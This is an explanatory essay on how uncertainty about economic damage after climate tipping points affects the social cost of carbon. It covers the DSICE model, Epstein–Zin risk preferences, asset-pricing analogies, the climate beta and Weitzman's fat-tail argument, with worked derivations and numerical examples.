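# Uncertain damage after a climate tipping point: its effect on the social cost of carbon and on the value of research

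## The social cost of carbon, climate tipping points and attitudes to risk

The social cost of carbon (SCC) is the present value of the harm done by one extra ton of emissions. Economists use it to work out how high a carbon price should be. Part of the harm is hard to estimate because warming may push part of the climate system, such as an ice sheet, past a tipping point. Beyond that threshold, the system shifts to a new state and does not return when temperatures fall. Nobody knows how much economic output the world would lose after such a shift.

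Two hypothetical worlds face this danger. In one, everybody knows that tipping would cost 10 percent of output every year from then on. In the other, tipping would cost either nothing or 20 percent, with even odds, and nobody can tell which before it happens. The average loss is 10 percent in both worlds. Should the carbon price also be the same in both?

Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2015) argue in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* that uncertainty about the loss after a climate tipping point raises the SCC, much as risk raises the return that investors demand on shares. The increase is proportional to the variance of the loss, a measure of its spread. They add that the variance partly reflects ignorance, so economists could use a model like theirs to find the studies that would reduce policymakers' uncertainty at the lowest cost. A study's worth in this sense is its value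 of information, the expected gain in welfare from knowing something before a decision instead of after it.

### From a ton of emissions to a carbon price

Economists compute the SCC with an integrated assessment model, which combines the economy, emissions, warming and damages in one set of equations. They run it twice, the second time with a small extra pulse of emissions in one year, and convert the difference in damages over the following centuries into a present value per ton. In 2023, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did this for 10,000 scenarios and took the average. Its central value was $190 per ton of CO2 in 2020 dollars, according to Resources for the Future's primer for state officials, *Adopting the Social Cost of Carbon for State Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

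Estimates are often confused because some economists count tons of carbon (tC) and others count tons of CO2. One ton of carbon makes 3.67 tons of CO2, so the EPA's figure equals about $697 per tC. An earlier estimate by the economist William Nordhaus, $35 per tC in 2008, equals less than $10 per ton of CO2.

Nordhaus obtained that estimate from DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), the best-known integrated assessment model, which he first built in 1992. Cai (2025) sets out its equations in *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models*. Capital, labor and a given level of productivity produce output. Output causes emissions, except for a share μ that society pays to avoid. The carbon moves between the air, the upper ocean and the deep ocean, and the carbon in the air warms the surface. Warming of T degrees multiplies output by 1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²), where π₁ and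 π₂ are fixed parameters. An imaginary planner chooses consumption and μ at each date to maximize the discounted sum of human welfare. Nothing in DICE is random, so the planner knows exactly what effect each ton of emissions will have.

In models of this family, the SCC is the welfare lost from one more ton of carbon in the atmosphere, divided by the welfare gained from one more dollar of capital. Risk can increase both the harm from the extra ton and the value of the extra dollar, so Cai and colleagues warn that a change in risk may raise or lower the SCC.

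The optimal carbon price makes emitters bear the SCC. They cut emissions until avoiding one more ton would cost as much as paying the price for it, and as long as some emissions remain, the optimal price equals the SCC. Once emissions have fallen to zero, a higher price has no further effect, and the SCC may be far above the price needed to keep them there. The carbon price a country actually charges may differ from the optimal one. In Canada, it depends on emissions targets and the other policies in force, as Environment and Climate Change Canada explains in *Social cost of greenhouse gas emissions*.

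Governments mostly use the SCC to value avoided emissions when they weigh regulations and investments. Environment and Climate Change Canada prescribes C$275 (in 2021 dollars) per ton of CO2 for 2026, and Resources for the Future counted at least 15 US states that had applied an SCC by early 2026. The US federal government has all but stopped using it since Clark (2025), in *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154, Entitled "Unleashing American Energy"*, told federal agencies that cases calling for a money value on emissions would be "few to none."

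### Damage that cooling does not undo

Damage in DICE depends only on the current temperature, so the loss of output would shrink again if the planet cooled. But cooling the air would not rebuild the Greenland ice sheet once its melting had passed a tipping point, and the coasts would stay flooded. The ice holds enough water to raise the world's seas by about seven meters. In 2008 the climate scientist Tim Lenton and colleagues judged that the melting, once under way, would go on for more than 300 years and could raise sea level by half a meter to a meter per century.

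To represent this, Cai and colleagues built DSICE (Dynamic Stochastic Integration of Climate and the Economy), a version of DICE that adds a term, J, to the damage equation. The model multiplies output by (1 − J)/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²). Before tipping, J is zero and the formula is the same as in DICE. After tipping, J rises in steps to a final value, the post-tipping damage level, which is the share of output permanently lost. Suppose that warming by itself reduces output by 2 percent and that J has settled at 10 percent. Output is then 0.98 × 0.90, or about 88 percent of what it would have been. If the temperature later returns to its preindustrial level, only the 2 percent loss is reversed.

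Official values for the social cost of carbon can miss damage from tipping points. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, recommends €345 or €990 per ton of CO2 emitted in 2025, depending on how much weight the user gives to future generations. Its *Greenhouse Gas Emissions* page lists tipping points among the effects that these values leave out or count only in part.

DSICE models the start of tipping with a hazard rate, the probability that tipping starts in a given year if it has not started before. The hazard rate is zero below an onset temperature T₀. When the temperature T is above T₀, it equals 1 − exp(−λ(T − T₀)), where λ sets how fast the hazard rises with warming. With an illustrative λ of 0.003, if the temperature stays one degree above the onset level, the chance of tipping is 0.3 percent a year and about 14 percent over fifty years. At two degrees above, it is 0.6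 percent a year and about 26 percent over fifty years.

Other economists have assumed a fixed threshold temperature instead. Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2013) object, in *The Social Cost of Stochastic and Irreversible Climate Change*, that a society could then conclude that any temperature it has reached without tipping is safe forever. With a hazard rate, tipping can still start later, without further warming or even while the planet cools. Oddly, though, the hazard rate does not fall however long the ice survives. With λ = 0.003, a climate held one degree above the onset level for a thousand years would have a 95 percent probability of tipping. This matters less for decisions over the next century or so, and the hazard rate does reflect that nobody knows how close the danger is.

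The possibility of an irreversible tipping event changes the best timing of climate policy. In Nordhaus's DICE model, a ton emitted today does harm only for as long as it keeps the planet warmer, and the best policy, known as the policy ramp, starts with modest cuts and tightens them steeply over the century. Once tipping is possible, an early ton also raises the risk of tipping in every later year in which its warmth persists, and earlier tipping means more years of loss. Delaying cuts is therefore riskier, because later cuts can lower the temperature but cannot reverse a collapse that has begun. In 2012, three economists added a random, irreversible tipping event of low probability and low impact to DICE. The extra carbon tax it justified was roughly flat over time, whereas Nordhaus, who had used an average loss in place of a random event, had found an extra tax that started small and rose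 substantially.

Nobody knows whether and when tipping will start, how long the change will take, or how much the final state will harm the economy. The hazard rate describes the first of these uncertainties. Lenton and colleagues put the duration at about ten years for the loss of Arctic summer sea ice and at centuries for Greenland. The guesses of final damage that economists had published by 2015 ran from about 5 to 30 percent of output. In DSICE all three uncertain quantities are random. The stages between the start of tipping and its final state have random lengths, and the final J is drawn from a distribution with a given mean and a variance of q times the mean squared, where q is the relative spread.

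The question about the two worlds concerns only the spread of the final J. A risk-averse society also dislikes not knowing when tipping will come, and would pay something to reduce that danger even if it knew exactly how large the eventual loss would be. To isolate the effect of the spread in J, an economist has to compare two model runs that have the same hazard rate, durations and average loss, and differ only in the variance of the loss.

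### What a society would give up to avoid a gamble

Suppose consumption is 100 before tipping, and tipping cuts it by the same percentage as output. With the known loss, consumption falls to 90. With the coin toss, it either stays at 100 or falls to 80, so its mean is also 90. The variance of the share lost, which is the average squared distance from its mean, is zero for the known loss. For the coin toss it is 0.1² = 0.01, because the share lost is always 10 percentage points away from its mean of 10 percent. Dividing this variance by the square of the mean loss, which is also 0.01, gives a relative spread q of 1.

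Most people would prefer a certain consumption of 90 to an even chance of 80 or 100, because falling from 90 to 80 hurts them more than rising from 90 to 100 pleases them. They would accept somewhat less than 90 for certain to avoid the gamble. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount they consider equally good, and the higher their risk aversion, γ, the further it lies below the average. The usual formula is (E[C^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ)), where C is consumption and E takes the average over the possible outcomes. A society that cares only about averages has γ = 0, and its certainty equivalent here is 90. With γ = 2 it is 88.9. With γ = 10 it is 85.2, so the society would give up more than 5 percent of its average consumption to avoid the gamble. Measured from 100, it considers an even chance of losing nothing or 20 percent as bad as a sure loss of 14.8 percent.

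An extra ton of emissions raises the probability of crossing the tipping point and facing uncertain damage. The worse people judge that prospect to be, the more they value preventing it, and the higher the social cost of carbon (SCC). The risk premium is the part of the SCC that is due to the spread of possible outcomes rather than their average.

Averaging many runs of a deterministic model does not capture this premium. An economist could run DICE once with a post-tipping loss of zero and once with a loss of 20 percent, then average the two carbon prices, but in each run the planner already knows the loss. As Cai and colleagues put it, this exercise addresses the uncertainty of the modeler but not that of the decision maker, who has to set one price before knowing the loss.

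In most climate models γ cannot be chosen freely, because it also governs how willing people are to shift consumption between dates. DICE measures the welfare that a person gets from consumption c as c^(1−η)/(1−η) and adds it up over time, where η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as people get richer. If η is large, people dislike consumption that differs between heads and tails, and for the same reason they dislike consumption that differs between this decade and a later, richer one. Their willingness to shift consumption between dates is the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, ψ, which measures how much faster they let consumption grow when the interest rate rises by a point. Under these standard preferences γ equals η and ψ equals 1/η, so γ = 1/ψ. Nordhaus's 2008 version has η = 2, and hence γ = 2 and ψ = 0.5.

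The tie between γ and ψ causes a serious problem when a modeler tries to make the planner cautious. Setting γ = 10 forces ψ down to 0.1. In a steadily growing economy, the discount rate, which economists use to convert future losses into present values, includes the growth rate divided by ψ. With growth of 2 percent a year, that term alone is 20 percent a year, so $100 of damage fifty years from now is worth about one cent today. A planner meant to be cautious about the collapse of an ice sheet would therefore give almost no weight to damage more than a few decades away.

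Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin proposed a way out in 1989, and Cai, Judd and Lontzek use it in DSICE. Epstein–Zin preferences build welfare up year by year, in two steps. The planner first reduces next year's uncertain welfare to a certainty equivalent, using γ alone:

CEₜ = (Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

The planner then combines this sure amount with present consumption, using ψ alone:

Uₜ = [(1−β)·cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + β·CEₜ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

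Here β, slightly below 1, is the weight on the future, and the equation omits population for simplicity. If γ equals 1/ψ, the exponents in the two steps cancel and the equation simplifies to Uₜ^(1−γ) = (1−β)·cₜ^(1−γ) + β·Eₜ[Uₜ₊₁^(1−γ)], which gives the discounted sum used in DICE. If γ and 1/ψ differ, a modeler can make society very averse to risk without making it impatient.

In their main case, Cai and colleagues take γ = 10 and ψ = 1.5 from research on the stock market, where investors have demanded far higher returns for bearing risk than standard preferences can explain. They concede that climate risks have no direct link to share returns, but argue that the returns still show what people would pay to make their consumption safer. This argument matters because, in the 2013 simulations, the spread of possible damage had little effect on the carbon tax when γ was below 2 but a large effect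 when γ was high.

With Epstein–Zin preferences, unlike standard ones, people can prefer to learn the outcome of a gamble early even if they can do nothing with the knowledge. They do so when γ is greater than 1/ψ, as it is in this main case. A study of ice sheets can therefore have value in such a model even if it changes no decision.

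## Theory: how the spread of possible damage enters the carbon price

Cai and colleagues used a few million core hours on a supercomputer to solve DSICE for all their cases, but a reader can check by hand, in a simplified version of the model, why the spread of the post-tipping damage level J raises the social cost of carbon (SCC). In this version, tipping either starts next year or never starts. If it starts, the whole loss arrives at once and lasts forever, and everybody learns its size that same year. In DSICE, tipping can start in any year and the loss builds up in stages, but people still learn the final loss as soon as tipping starts. Cai and colleagues call this "a stark simplification," because in reality the world would find out how bad the damage is only as it unfolds.

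### The sure loss that is as bad as the gamble

Suppose society saves the same share of its output after tipping as before. Its consumption in every later year is then (1 − J) times what it would have been without tipping. Under Epstein–Zin preferences, cutting consumption by the same percentage in every year cuts welfare by that percentage, whatever the values of γ and ψ. To value an uncertain J, society therefore only needs the certainty equivalent of 1 − J, which depends on γ but not on ψ because the gamble does not shift consumption between dates.

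Let J* be the sure loss that society considers as bad as the uncertain one. The certainty-equivalent formula gives

1 − J* = (E[(1−J)^(1−γ)])^(1/(1−γ))

The variance does not appear in this formula, although it is exact. An approximation brings it out. Write J = m + ε, where m is the mean loss and ε is the surprise, which averages zero and has variance v. Raise both sides of the formula to the power 1 − γ, expand them in powers of the surprise, and divide by (1−m)^(1−γ). On the right, the term in ε vanishes because good and bad surprises cancel on average. The term in ε² stays, and the right side becomes 1 + γ(γ−1)v/[2(1−m)²]. On the left, write J* = m + x, where x is the extra sure loss that makes up for the uncertainty. If x is small, the left side is about 1 + (γ−1)x/(1−m). Setting the two sides equal gives x = γv/[2(1−m)], and so

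J* ≈ m + γv/[2(1−m)]

The extra loss is proportional to the variance and to risk aversion. It is divided by 1 − m because a swing of a given size hurts more when less consumption is left. In *Risk aversion in the small and in the large*, Pratt (2013, first published in 1964) measured risk aversion with an approximation of this kind. He also considered risks as a proportion of total assets, which is the form the tipping risk takes.

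In DSICE, the final loss has three equally likely values: the mean, and values above and below it by √(1.5q) times the mean. The variance is therefore q times the square of the mean. In the main case the mean is 5 percent and q is 0.2, so the possible losses are 2.26, 5 and 7.74 percent, and the variance is 0.0005. With γ = 2, the extra loss is 2 × 0.0005/(2 × 0.95), or about 0.05 percentage points, and J* is 5.05 percent. With γ = 10, the extra loss is five times as large and J* is 5.26 percent. The widest spread in the 2015 simulations has a mean of 10 percent and a q of 0.4, so the possible losses are 2.25, 10 and 17.75 percent. The variance is then 0.004, eight times as large as in the main case, and with γ = 10 society considers the gamble as bad as a sure loss of about 12.1 percent.

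The table compares the approximation with the exact formula for these two gambles and two wider ones: the coin toss between no loss and a 20 percent loss, and a coin toss between losses of 10 and 30 percent. The last comes from a disaster case that Cai and colleagues examined in 2013.

| Possible losses, equal odds | Variance | J*, γ = 2: approximate | J*, γ = 2: exact | J*, γ = 10: approximate | J*, γ = 10: exact |
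|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.26, 5 or 7.74% | 0.0005 | 5.05% | 5.05% | 5.26% | 5.26% |
| 2.25, 10 or 17.75% | 0.004 | 10.44% | 10.45% | 12.22% | 12.13% |
| 0 or 20% | 0.01 | 11.11% | 11.11% | 15.56% | 14.80% |
| 10 or 30% | 0.01 | 21.25% | 21.25% | 26.25% | 25.22% |

For the gambles that DSICE uses, the approximation is off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. It has two errors that partly offset each other. Dropping the higher powers of ε understates the harm from the worst outcome, and treating x as small overstates the equivalent sure loss. For the wider gambles the second error is larger, and at γ = 10 the approximation is too high by 0.8 to 1 percentage point.

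The effect of the spread also depends on the mean loss. Because v equals q × m², the extra loss as a fraction of the mean loss is γqm/[2(1−m)]. With γ = 10, this is 5 percent in the main case and 22 percent in the wide one. If the mean loss is 2.5 percent, even a q of 0.4 adds only 5 percent to it. So the spread matters little unless the tipping point's average damage is large.

### From the equivalent loss to the price of a ton

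An extra ton of carbon slightly raises p, the probability that tipping starts next year, but does not change J. A rough estimate of the harm is the increase in p times J*, measured as a share of all future consumption. This estimate already includes a part that grows in proportion to the variance, but it is too low because a risk-averse society also dislikes the uncertainty about whether tipping will start.

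To include both gambles, apply the certainty equivalent to them together. With probability 1 − p society keeps its full welfare U, and with probability p it keeps (1−J)U. The certainty equivalent is

U × [(1−p) + p·E[(1−J)^(1−γ)]]^(1/(1−γ))

When p is small, as it is in any single year, each unit of added probability costs society a share L of its welfare, where

L = (E[(1−J)^(1−γ)] − 1)/(γ−1)

Expanding in powers of the surprise as before gives

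L ≈ [(1−m)^(1−γ) − 1]/(γ−1) + γv/[2(1−m)^(1+γ)]

The part before the plus sign is what society would lose per unit of probability if it knew that the damage from tipping would equal the mean. With γ = 10 and a mean of 10 percent, it is 17.6 percent, well above the 10 percent loss itself. The difference reflects society's dislike of being struck by a rare disaster, and it would remain even if scientists could predict the damage perfectly. The part after the plus sign comes from the spread. In the wide case, the spread raises L from 17.6 to 24.5 percent (computed exactly), an increase of 39 percent. In the main case, with a mean of 5 percent, it raises L from 6.5 to 7.0 percent, an increase of 7 percent.

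To get from L to a price per ton, multiply it by the increase in the probability of tipping that one ton causes and by the present value of future consumption. In DSICE this happens for every later year in which the ton still warms the planet. Then add the ordinary harm from warming, which does not depend on tipping. The result has the form

SCC ≈ a + b·v

Here a contains the ordinary harm and the harm from a tipping loss of known size, and b·v is the risk premium. The slope b grows somewhat faster than γ. With a mean loss of 5 percent, the factor γ/[2(1−m)^(1+γ)] is 1.2 at γ = 2 and 8.8 at γ = 10. The slope also grows with the hazard parameter λ, because the warming from a ton then adds more to the chance of tipping. The elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ has no effect on L, but it scales a and b because it changes how much future consumption is worth today.

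The spread also raises the SCC's denominator, the value of an extra dollar of capital, because the dollar may be needed after a collapse. But a collapse happens only with probability p. If p is 0.3 percent, the wide spread raises the value of a dollar next year by about 0.2 percent, compared with the 39 percent increase in L, so the change in the denominator barely matters in the simplified model.

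The risk premium is almost, but not exactly, proportional to the variance. With a mean of 10 percent and γ = 10, doubling the variance from 0.002 to 0.004 multiplies the premium by 2.08, because higher powers of the surprise also contribute. This curvature is too small to see on a graph. In 2015, Cai and colleagues computed the SCC for 2,430 combinations of parameters and found it linear in q in all of them, with a steeper slope at higher γ.

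The risk premium reflects the value of keeping p low, so it exists only while society can still prevent or delay tipping. Once tipping starts, further cuts cannot stop it, and in the model the size of the loss is no longer uncertain. Cai notes that the SCC then drops immediately and sharply, even though most of the damage is still to come.

### Emission cuts as insurance

Cai and colleagues explain the straight line by comparing climate damage with shares. The comparison rests on a model by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas (1978), in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy*, imagined identical consumers who own shares in a number of productive units. Output varies at random and nobody can store it, so people always consume all of it. The price of a share has to adjust until they are content to hold every share that exists. At that price, the welfare a person gives up today by buying one more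 share equals the welfare they expect from its dividend and resale value tomorrow. Cochrane, in *Asset Pricing*, a standard textbook, writes this as

price = E[β × u′(c next year)/u′(c this year) × payoff]

where u′(c) is the welfare gained from one more dollar when consumption is c, and β is the weight on the future. If a dollar were always worth the same, the price would just be the average payoff, discounted. Lucas worked through this case as a starting point. For risk-averse people, however, a dollar is worth more in lean years than in fat ones. The price is therefore the discounted average payoff plus a correction for the covariance between the payoff and the value of a dollar. Covariance is a measure of how far two quantities move together.

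Shares tend to do well when everybody is doing well, so their correction is negative, which means they sell at a discount and earn a high return on average. Insurance has a positive correction. Cochrane, quoted in *Consumption‐Based Asset Pricing in Insurance Markets*, calls it an extreme example, because the check arrives when the house has burned down and people gladly pay more for a policy than they expect to get back.

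Spending on emission cuts resembles insurance because preventing tipping saves the most consumption in the outcome where an extra dollar is worth most. In the wide case, with losses of 2.25, 10 or 17.75 percent and γ = 10, an extra dollar is worth 1.3 times as much after the mildest outcome as it would be without tipping, 2.9 times as much after the middle one, and 7.1 times as much after the worst. The worst outcome therefore makes up 73 percent of L, compared with 59 percent of the expected loss.

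In 1989, before the models existed, the climatologist Stephen Schneider told a US House committee that spending on emission cuts was like "buying insurance against the real possibility of large and potentially catastrophic climate change." Cai, Judd and Lontzek (2017), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risk*, quote this testimony and add that people buy insurance even though they lose money on it on average. An analyst who judged emission cuts only by their average return would therefore undervalue them.

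Unlike fire insurance, emission cuts make the loss less likely but pay nothing after it happens, so it is not obvious that a more risk-averse society should want more of them. If the loss is known, the variance of next year's output is proportional to p(1−p), where p is the probability of tipping. This variance is greatest when p is one half, so lowering p from 90 to 80 percent would increase it. Cai and colleagues point out that p stays below one half in all their cases, so cuts always reduce the variance of output and therefore of consumption. When the loss is uncertain and p is small, the variance of output is about p × m² × (1 + q), where m is the mean loss and q is the variance of the loss divided by m². With a q of 0.4, each unit reduction in p therefore removes 40 percent more variance than if the loss were known.

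In Lucas's model, the price of a risk depends on its covariance with total output. Cai and colleagues take the correlation between climate damage and output to be one, because damage is a fixed share of output and, once tipping has started, nothing else in this version of the model is random. Productivity grows along a known path. If output would have been Y without tipping, the damage is JY and actual output is (1−J)Y, so each extra dollar of damage reduces output by a dollar. Strictly, the correlation between damage and output is therefore minus one, while the correlation between the benefit of prevention and the need for it is positive.

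Cai and colleagues wrote in their 2013 paper that the covariance was "unity," which cannot be right, since a covariance depends on how much the variables vary. The later versions refer to the correlation instead. The covariance of JY and (1−J)Y is −vY², where v is the variance of J. It is proportional to v because the correlation is perfect, and this is why the risk premium is linear in v.

The perfect correlation holds when J is the only thing that can vary, but disappears once the economy has booms and slumps of its own. Damage then depends on how rich the world is as well as on J, and *The risk-adjusted carbon price* derives a pricing rule that allows for correlations between such risks. Cai and colleagues (2017) argue that society should discount tipping damage at a much lower rate than ordinary warming damage, because a permanent loss has little covariance with short-run fluctuations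 in consumption.

### A straight line that does not start at zero

The SCC is the sum of the intercept a and a risk premium proportional to the variance of the damage. The introduction to the 2015 paper says instead that the SCC itself is "proportional to the variance of uncertainty regarding damage." Taken literally, this would mean that the SCC is zero when the damage is known and that halving the variance halves the SCC. The paper later correctly describes a price-of-risk component that is linear in the variance. The intercept is usually much larger than the premium. In one of the 2017 simulations with a mean loss of 10 percent and γ = 10, the SCC is $349 per tC when the loss is known and $413 when q is 0.4, so the spread adds $64.

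Cai and colleagues also write that under standard preferences only the mean of the damage affects the SCC, not its variance. In 2013 they put the price of risk at zero for such preferences. But the formula for L contains γ and holds whether or not γ equals 1/ψ, so only a society with γ = 0 would ignore the spread. With γ = 2, the value in Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE, the wide spread raises L from 11.1 to 11.7 percent, a relative increase of 5 percent.

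The 2017 simulations show the same small effect. With ψ = 0.5 and γ = 2, preferences are standard because γ equals 1/ψ. In this case, if the mean loss is 10 percent and takes about five years to arrive, raising q from 0 to 0.4 lifts the SCC from $74 to $75 per tC at the lowest hazard rate and from $91 to $94 at the highest. The effect is small only because γ is small. At a γ of 10, which Epstein–Zin preferences allow, the spread becomes important.

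### What a narrower spread would save

The risk premium is proportional to the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. The standard deviation is the usual measure of the typical distance from the mean, and halving it cuts the premium by three quarters.

The wide case has a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. Suppose research halves it to 3.2 points without changing the mean of 10 percent. The possible losses are then 6.1, 10 and 13.9 percent. With γ = 10, the exact formula gives a J* of 10.55 percent, down from 12.13 percent. The extra loss due to the spread falls from 2.13 to 0.55 points, or by 74 percent, and the spread's contribution to L falls by 76 percent. Both differ slightly from the three-quarters fall in variance because of the higher powers of the surprise.

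The SCC falls by much less because the intercept does not change. In the 2017 example, removing three quarters of the $64 premium would lower the SCC from $413 to about $365 per tC, a cut of 12 percent. In practice, a study that narrowed the spread would also raise or lower the mean, and the intercept with it.

The first improvements in knowledge reduce the premium most. Cutting the standard deviation by a tenth removes 19 percent of the premium. Halving it removes 75 percent, and halving it again removes about another 19 percent of the original premium.

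## Theory: growth, extreme tails and unknown odds

The SCC rises linearly with the variance of the post-tipping damage level J only if the economy grows along a known path, no possible loss is ruinous, and the planner knows the odds. None of these conditions holds in reality. A risk premium can be negative when growth is uncertain, and infinite when there is even a tiny chance of ruin.

### Uncertain growth

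Nobody knows how rich the world will be in 2100. In DICE, damage is a share of output, so the same warming costs a rich world more dollars than a poor one. Cutting emissions then saves the most money when people need it least, which is the opposite of insurance. Bob Litterman, a financial economist, explained in a 2013 article for the Cato Institute that if climate damage is small compared with the uncertainty about growth, a risk premium lowers the carbon price below the level that average damage alone would justify.

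Uncertain growth also has an opposing effect. People who fear a poor future save more, and cutting emissions is a form of saving. Economists call this motive precaution, or prudence.

In *The risk-adjusted carbon price*, Ton van den Bremer and Frederick van der Ploeg combine both effects in the rate at which society discounts future damage. The lower this rate, the higher the SCC. When damage is proportional to output, the rate is

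r* = ρ + g/ψ − g − ½(1 + 1/ψ)γσ² + γσ²

Here ρ is impatience, g is average growth, and σ is the volatility of growth, the standard deviation of its yearly surprises. The term g/ψ raises the rate because richer people will value an extra dollar less. The term −g lowers it because damage grows with the economy. The next term, also negative, is precaution. The final term raises the rate, and van den Bremer and van der Ploeg call it the insurance effect: damage shrinks whenever output does, as if the world already held a policy against it. Collecting terms gives

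r* = ρ + (1/ψ − 1)(g − ½γσ²)

Growth risk therefore raises the SCC if the elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ is below 1, and lowers it if ψ is above 1. When ψ equals 1, the two effects cancel. Risk aversion γ determines the size of the effect but not its sign.

Economists disagree about whether ψ is above or below 1. Nordhaus's 2008 version of DICE has ψ = 0.5, so growth risk raises the carbon price. Finance economists usually choose a value above 1, because a value below 1 would imply that uncertainty raises share prices. With the ψ of 1.5 in Cai and colleagues' main case, growth risk of this simple kind lowers the carbon price.

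The formula's result also depends heavily on the choice of σ. Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg use a single volatility for share returns and GDP, which they call the most important drawback of their model. Returns vary by about 12 percent a year and world GDP growth by only 1.5 percent. With ρ at 1.5 percent, ψ at 0.67 and γ at 4.3, growth risk adds 163 percent to an SCC of $11.50 per ton of CO2 if σ comes from share returns, and 1 percent if it comes from GDP. A carbon price protects consumption, which fluctuates far less than share prices, so the 1 percent figure seems closer to the truth for ordinary booms and slumps. But van den Bremer and van der Ploeg also cite work by Ravi Bansal and colleagues in which the risk of shocks that change growth for decades multiplies the SCC by two or three.

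Damage may also be linked to the economy in ways other than proportionality. If warming turns out to be severe in the same futures in which the economy does badly for other reasons, emission cuts help most when people are poor. This insurance value raises the SCC in proportion to γ. But a poor economy also has less output exposed to damage, which lowers the SCC. The net effect is proportional to γ − 1, so the link raises the SCC if γ is above 1 and lowers it if γ is below 1. In one of the calibrations, the SCC is $34.10 per ton of CO2 if shocks to warming and GDP are unrelated, $40.10 if they always move in opposite directions and $28.10 if they always move together.

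Van den Bremer and van der Ploeg's formula also has a premium for uncertain damage, but it is zero if the distribution of damage is symmetric. In the simplified tipping model, by contrast, an evenly spaced spread of losses raises the price, because the losses are larger. They assume that damage is a few percent of output and drop terms in its square. In the tipping model, too, the effect of the spread vanishes as the mean loss approaches zero. Their result therefore fits the gradual harm from warming, not tipping, which they leave out.

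### The climate beta

In finance, an asset's beta measures whether it pays more in good times or bad. It is the percentage by which the asset's payoff rises when total consumption is 1 percent higher. Investors discount the payoff at the risk-free interest rate plus beta times the extra return they demand for bearing the risk of the whole economy. A positive beta therefore raises the discount rate, and a negative one, typical of insurance, lowers it.

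Dietz, Gollier and Kessler (2018), in *The climate beta*, estimated this number for emission cuts. Fast technical progress makes people richer but also raises emissions and warming, so earlier cuts bring a larger benefit, which makes beta positive. If the climate proves very sensitive to carbon, or the economy to warming, people are poorer when cuts are most useful, which makes beta negative. In 50,000 runs of the DICE model, with ten uncertain quantities drawn at random, the effect of technical progress was larger, and beta was close to 1 for benefits up to about a hundred years ahead. On this evidence, cutting emissions adds to the risk future generations bear rather than insuring them against it.

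A positive beta can still raise the value of emission cuts, because benefits that rise with consumption also grow as the economy grows. Dietz and colleagues use average growth of 2 percent and a volatility of 4 percent, roughly the US figures for the past century. With γ = 10, raising beta from 0 to 1 adds 1.6 percentage points to the discount rate but 2.1 points to the growth rate of the expected benefit. A higher beta would reduce the value of cuts only if beta were below −2.5. But much of the gain comes from average growth and would exist without any risk. A positive beta is therefore compatible with a high carbon price but is not evidence of a positive risk premium.

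In *The Climate Risk Premium*, Lemoine (2015) separated the parts of the premium under standard preferences, using a model in which warming slows the growth of consumption instead of cutting its level. Precaution raises the SCC, while the tendency of damage to scale with consumption lowers it. Lemoine calls a further channel growth insurance. If the economy turns out to be very sensitive to warming, past warming has already made people poor, and another ton hurts them more. Lemoine proves that uncertainty about growth, warming or damage raises the SCC if γ is above 1 and lowers it if γ is below 1. Standard preferences set ψ equal to 1/γ, so the result for growth risk agrees with the formula for r*.

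With γ = 2 and all the uncertainties switched on, Lemoine's SCC rises from $222 to $300 per ton of CO2. Precaution adds $489, damage scaling subtracts $471 and growth insurance adds $61. The first two terms are large and nearly cancel, which is a reason to treat the size of the net increase with caution. Uncertainty lowers the SCC by 26 percent with γ = 0.5 and more than doubles it with γ = 4. The published version, *The Climate Risk Premium* (2021), puts the increase at more than 20 percent over a 200-year horizon, with uncertainty about damage contributing the most. If warming reduces the level of consumption but not its growth, the effect of growth uncertainty becomes ambiguous.

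Traeger (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Analytic Climate Economy*, solved a full integrated assessment model in closed form, with formulas instead of a numerical search. The solution requires ψ to be fixed at 1, though γ can take any value. In this model the premium for climate risk is always positive, and under standard calibrations it adds about 50 percent to the SCC. The premium arises because each ton emitted makes the future climate more uncertain as well as warmer, and a risk-averse society pays to avoid both. Earlier closed-form models had no premium because they set both γ and ψ to 1 and left out the nonlinear parts of the climate system.

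When γ is above 1, uncertain damage raises the carbon price in both Lemoine's model and the tipping model. Whether growth risk raises or lowers the price is disputed, and with ψ = 1.5 it may offset part of the premium for tipping. Cai and colleagues therefore ran DSICE with both risks together.

### When a rare loss dominates

Litterman's argument depends on damage being small. Money and Banking's *Climate Finance*, a 2021 commentary, contrasts it with the view of Robert Barro and Martin Weitzman that climate damage could be severe enough to reduce consumption by itself. Emission cuts would then bring benefits in the worst states of the world, so society should discount those benefits at a low rate. In such cases the variance is a poor guide to the premium.

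A gamble with a 99 percent chance of a 9.36 percent loss and a 1 percent chance of a 72.93 percent loss has a mean loss of 10 percent and a variance of 0.004, the same as in the widest case of the 2015 simulations. With γ = 10, the variance formula therefore gives an equivalent sure loss J* of 12.2 percent for both the gamble and the simulated losses. That is nearly exact for the simulated losses, but the exact figure for the gamble is 54.9 percent. A study that ruled out the larger loss would lower J* to 9.4 percent. At γ = 2, the exact figures are 10.4 percent for the simulated losses and 11.4 percent for the gamble, so the rare loss matters much less to a society that is only mildly averse to risk.

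Weitzman took this reasoning to its limit in 2009, in what he called the dismal theorem. Scientists have to infer the spread of possible climate outcomes from limited data. If they knew the spread, the probability of an extreme outcome might fall off as fast as in a normal bell curve. Because they don't, they have to average over many possible spreads, including very wide ones. The resulting distribution has a fat tail, meaning that the probability of extreme outcomes declines only slowly. Traeger notes that in 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated a chance of up to 10 percent that a doubling of CO2 would eventually warm the planet by more than 6°C.

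Suppose the chance that consumption halves n times is 1 percent divided by n². With γ = 2, each halving makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. The case of five halvings then adds 0.4 to the expected value of a future dollar, and the case of ten adds 105. These terms keep growing, so the expected value is infinite. Society should then give up almost everything it has today to deliver one more certain dollar to the future, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis breaks down. If the chance instead fell tenfold with each halving, the expected value would be finite at γ = 2 but infinite at γ = 4, where each halving makes a dollar sixteen times as valuable.

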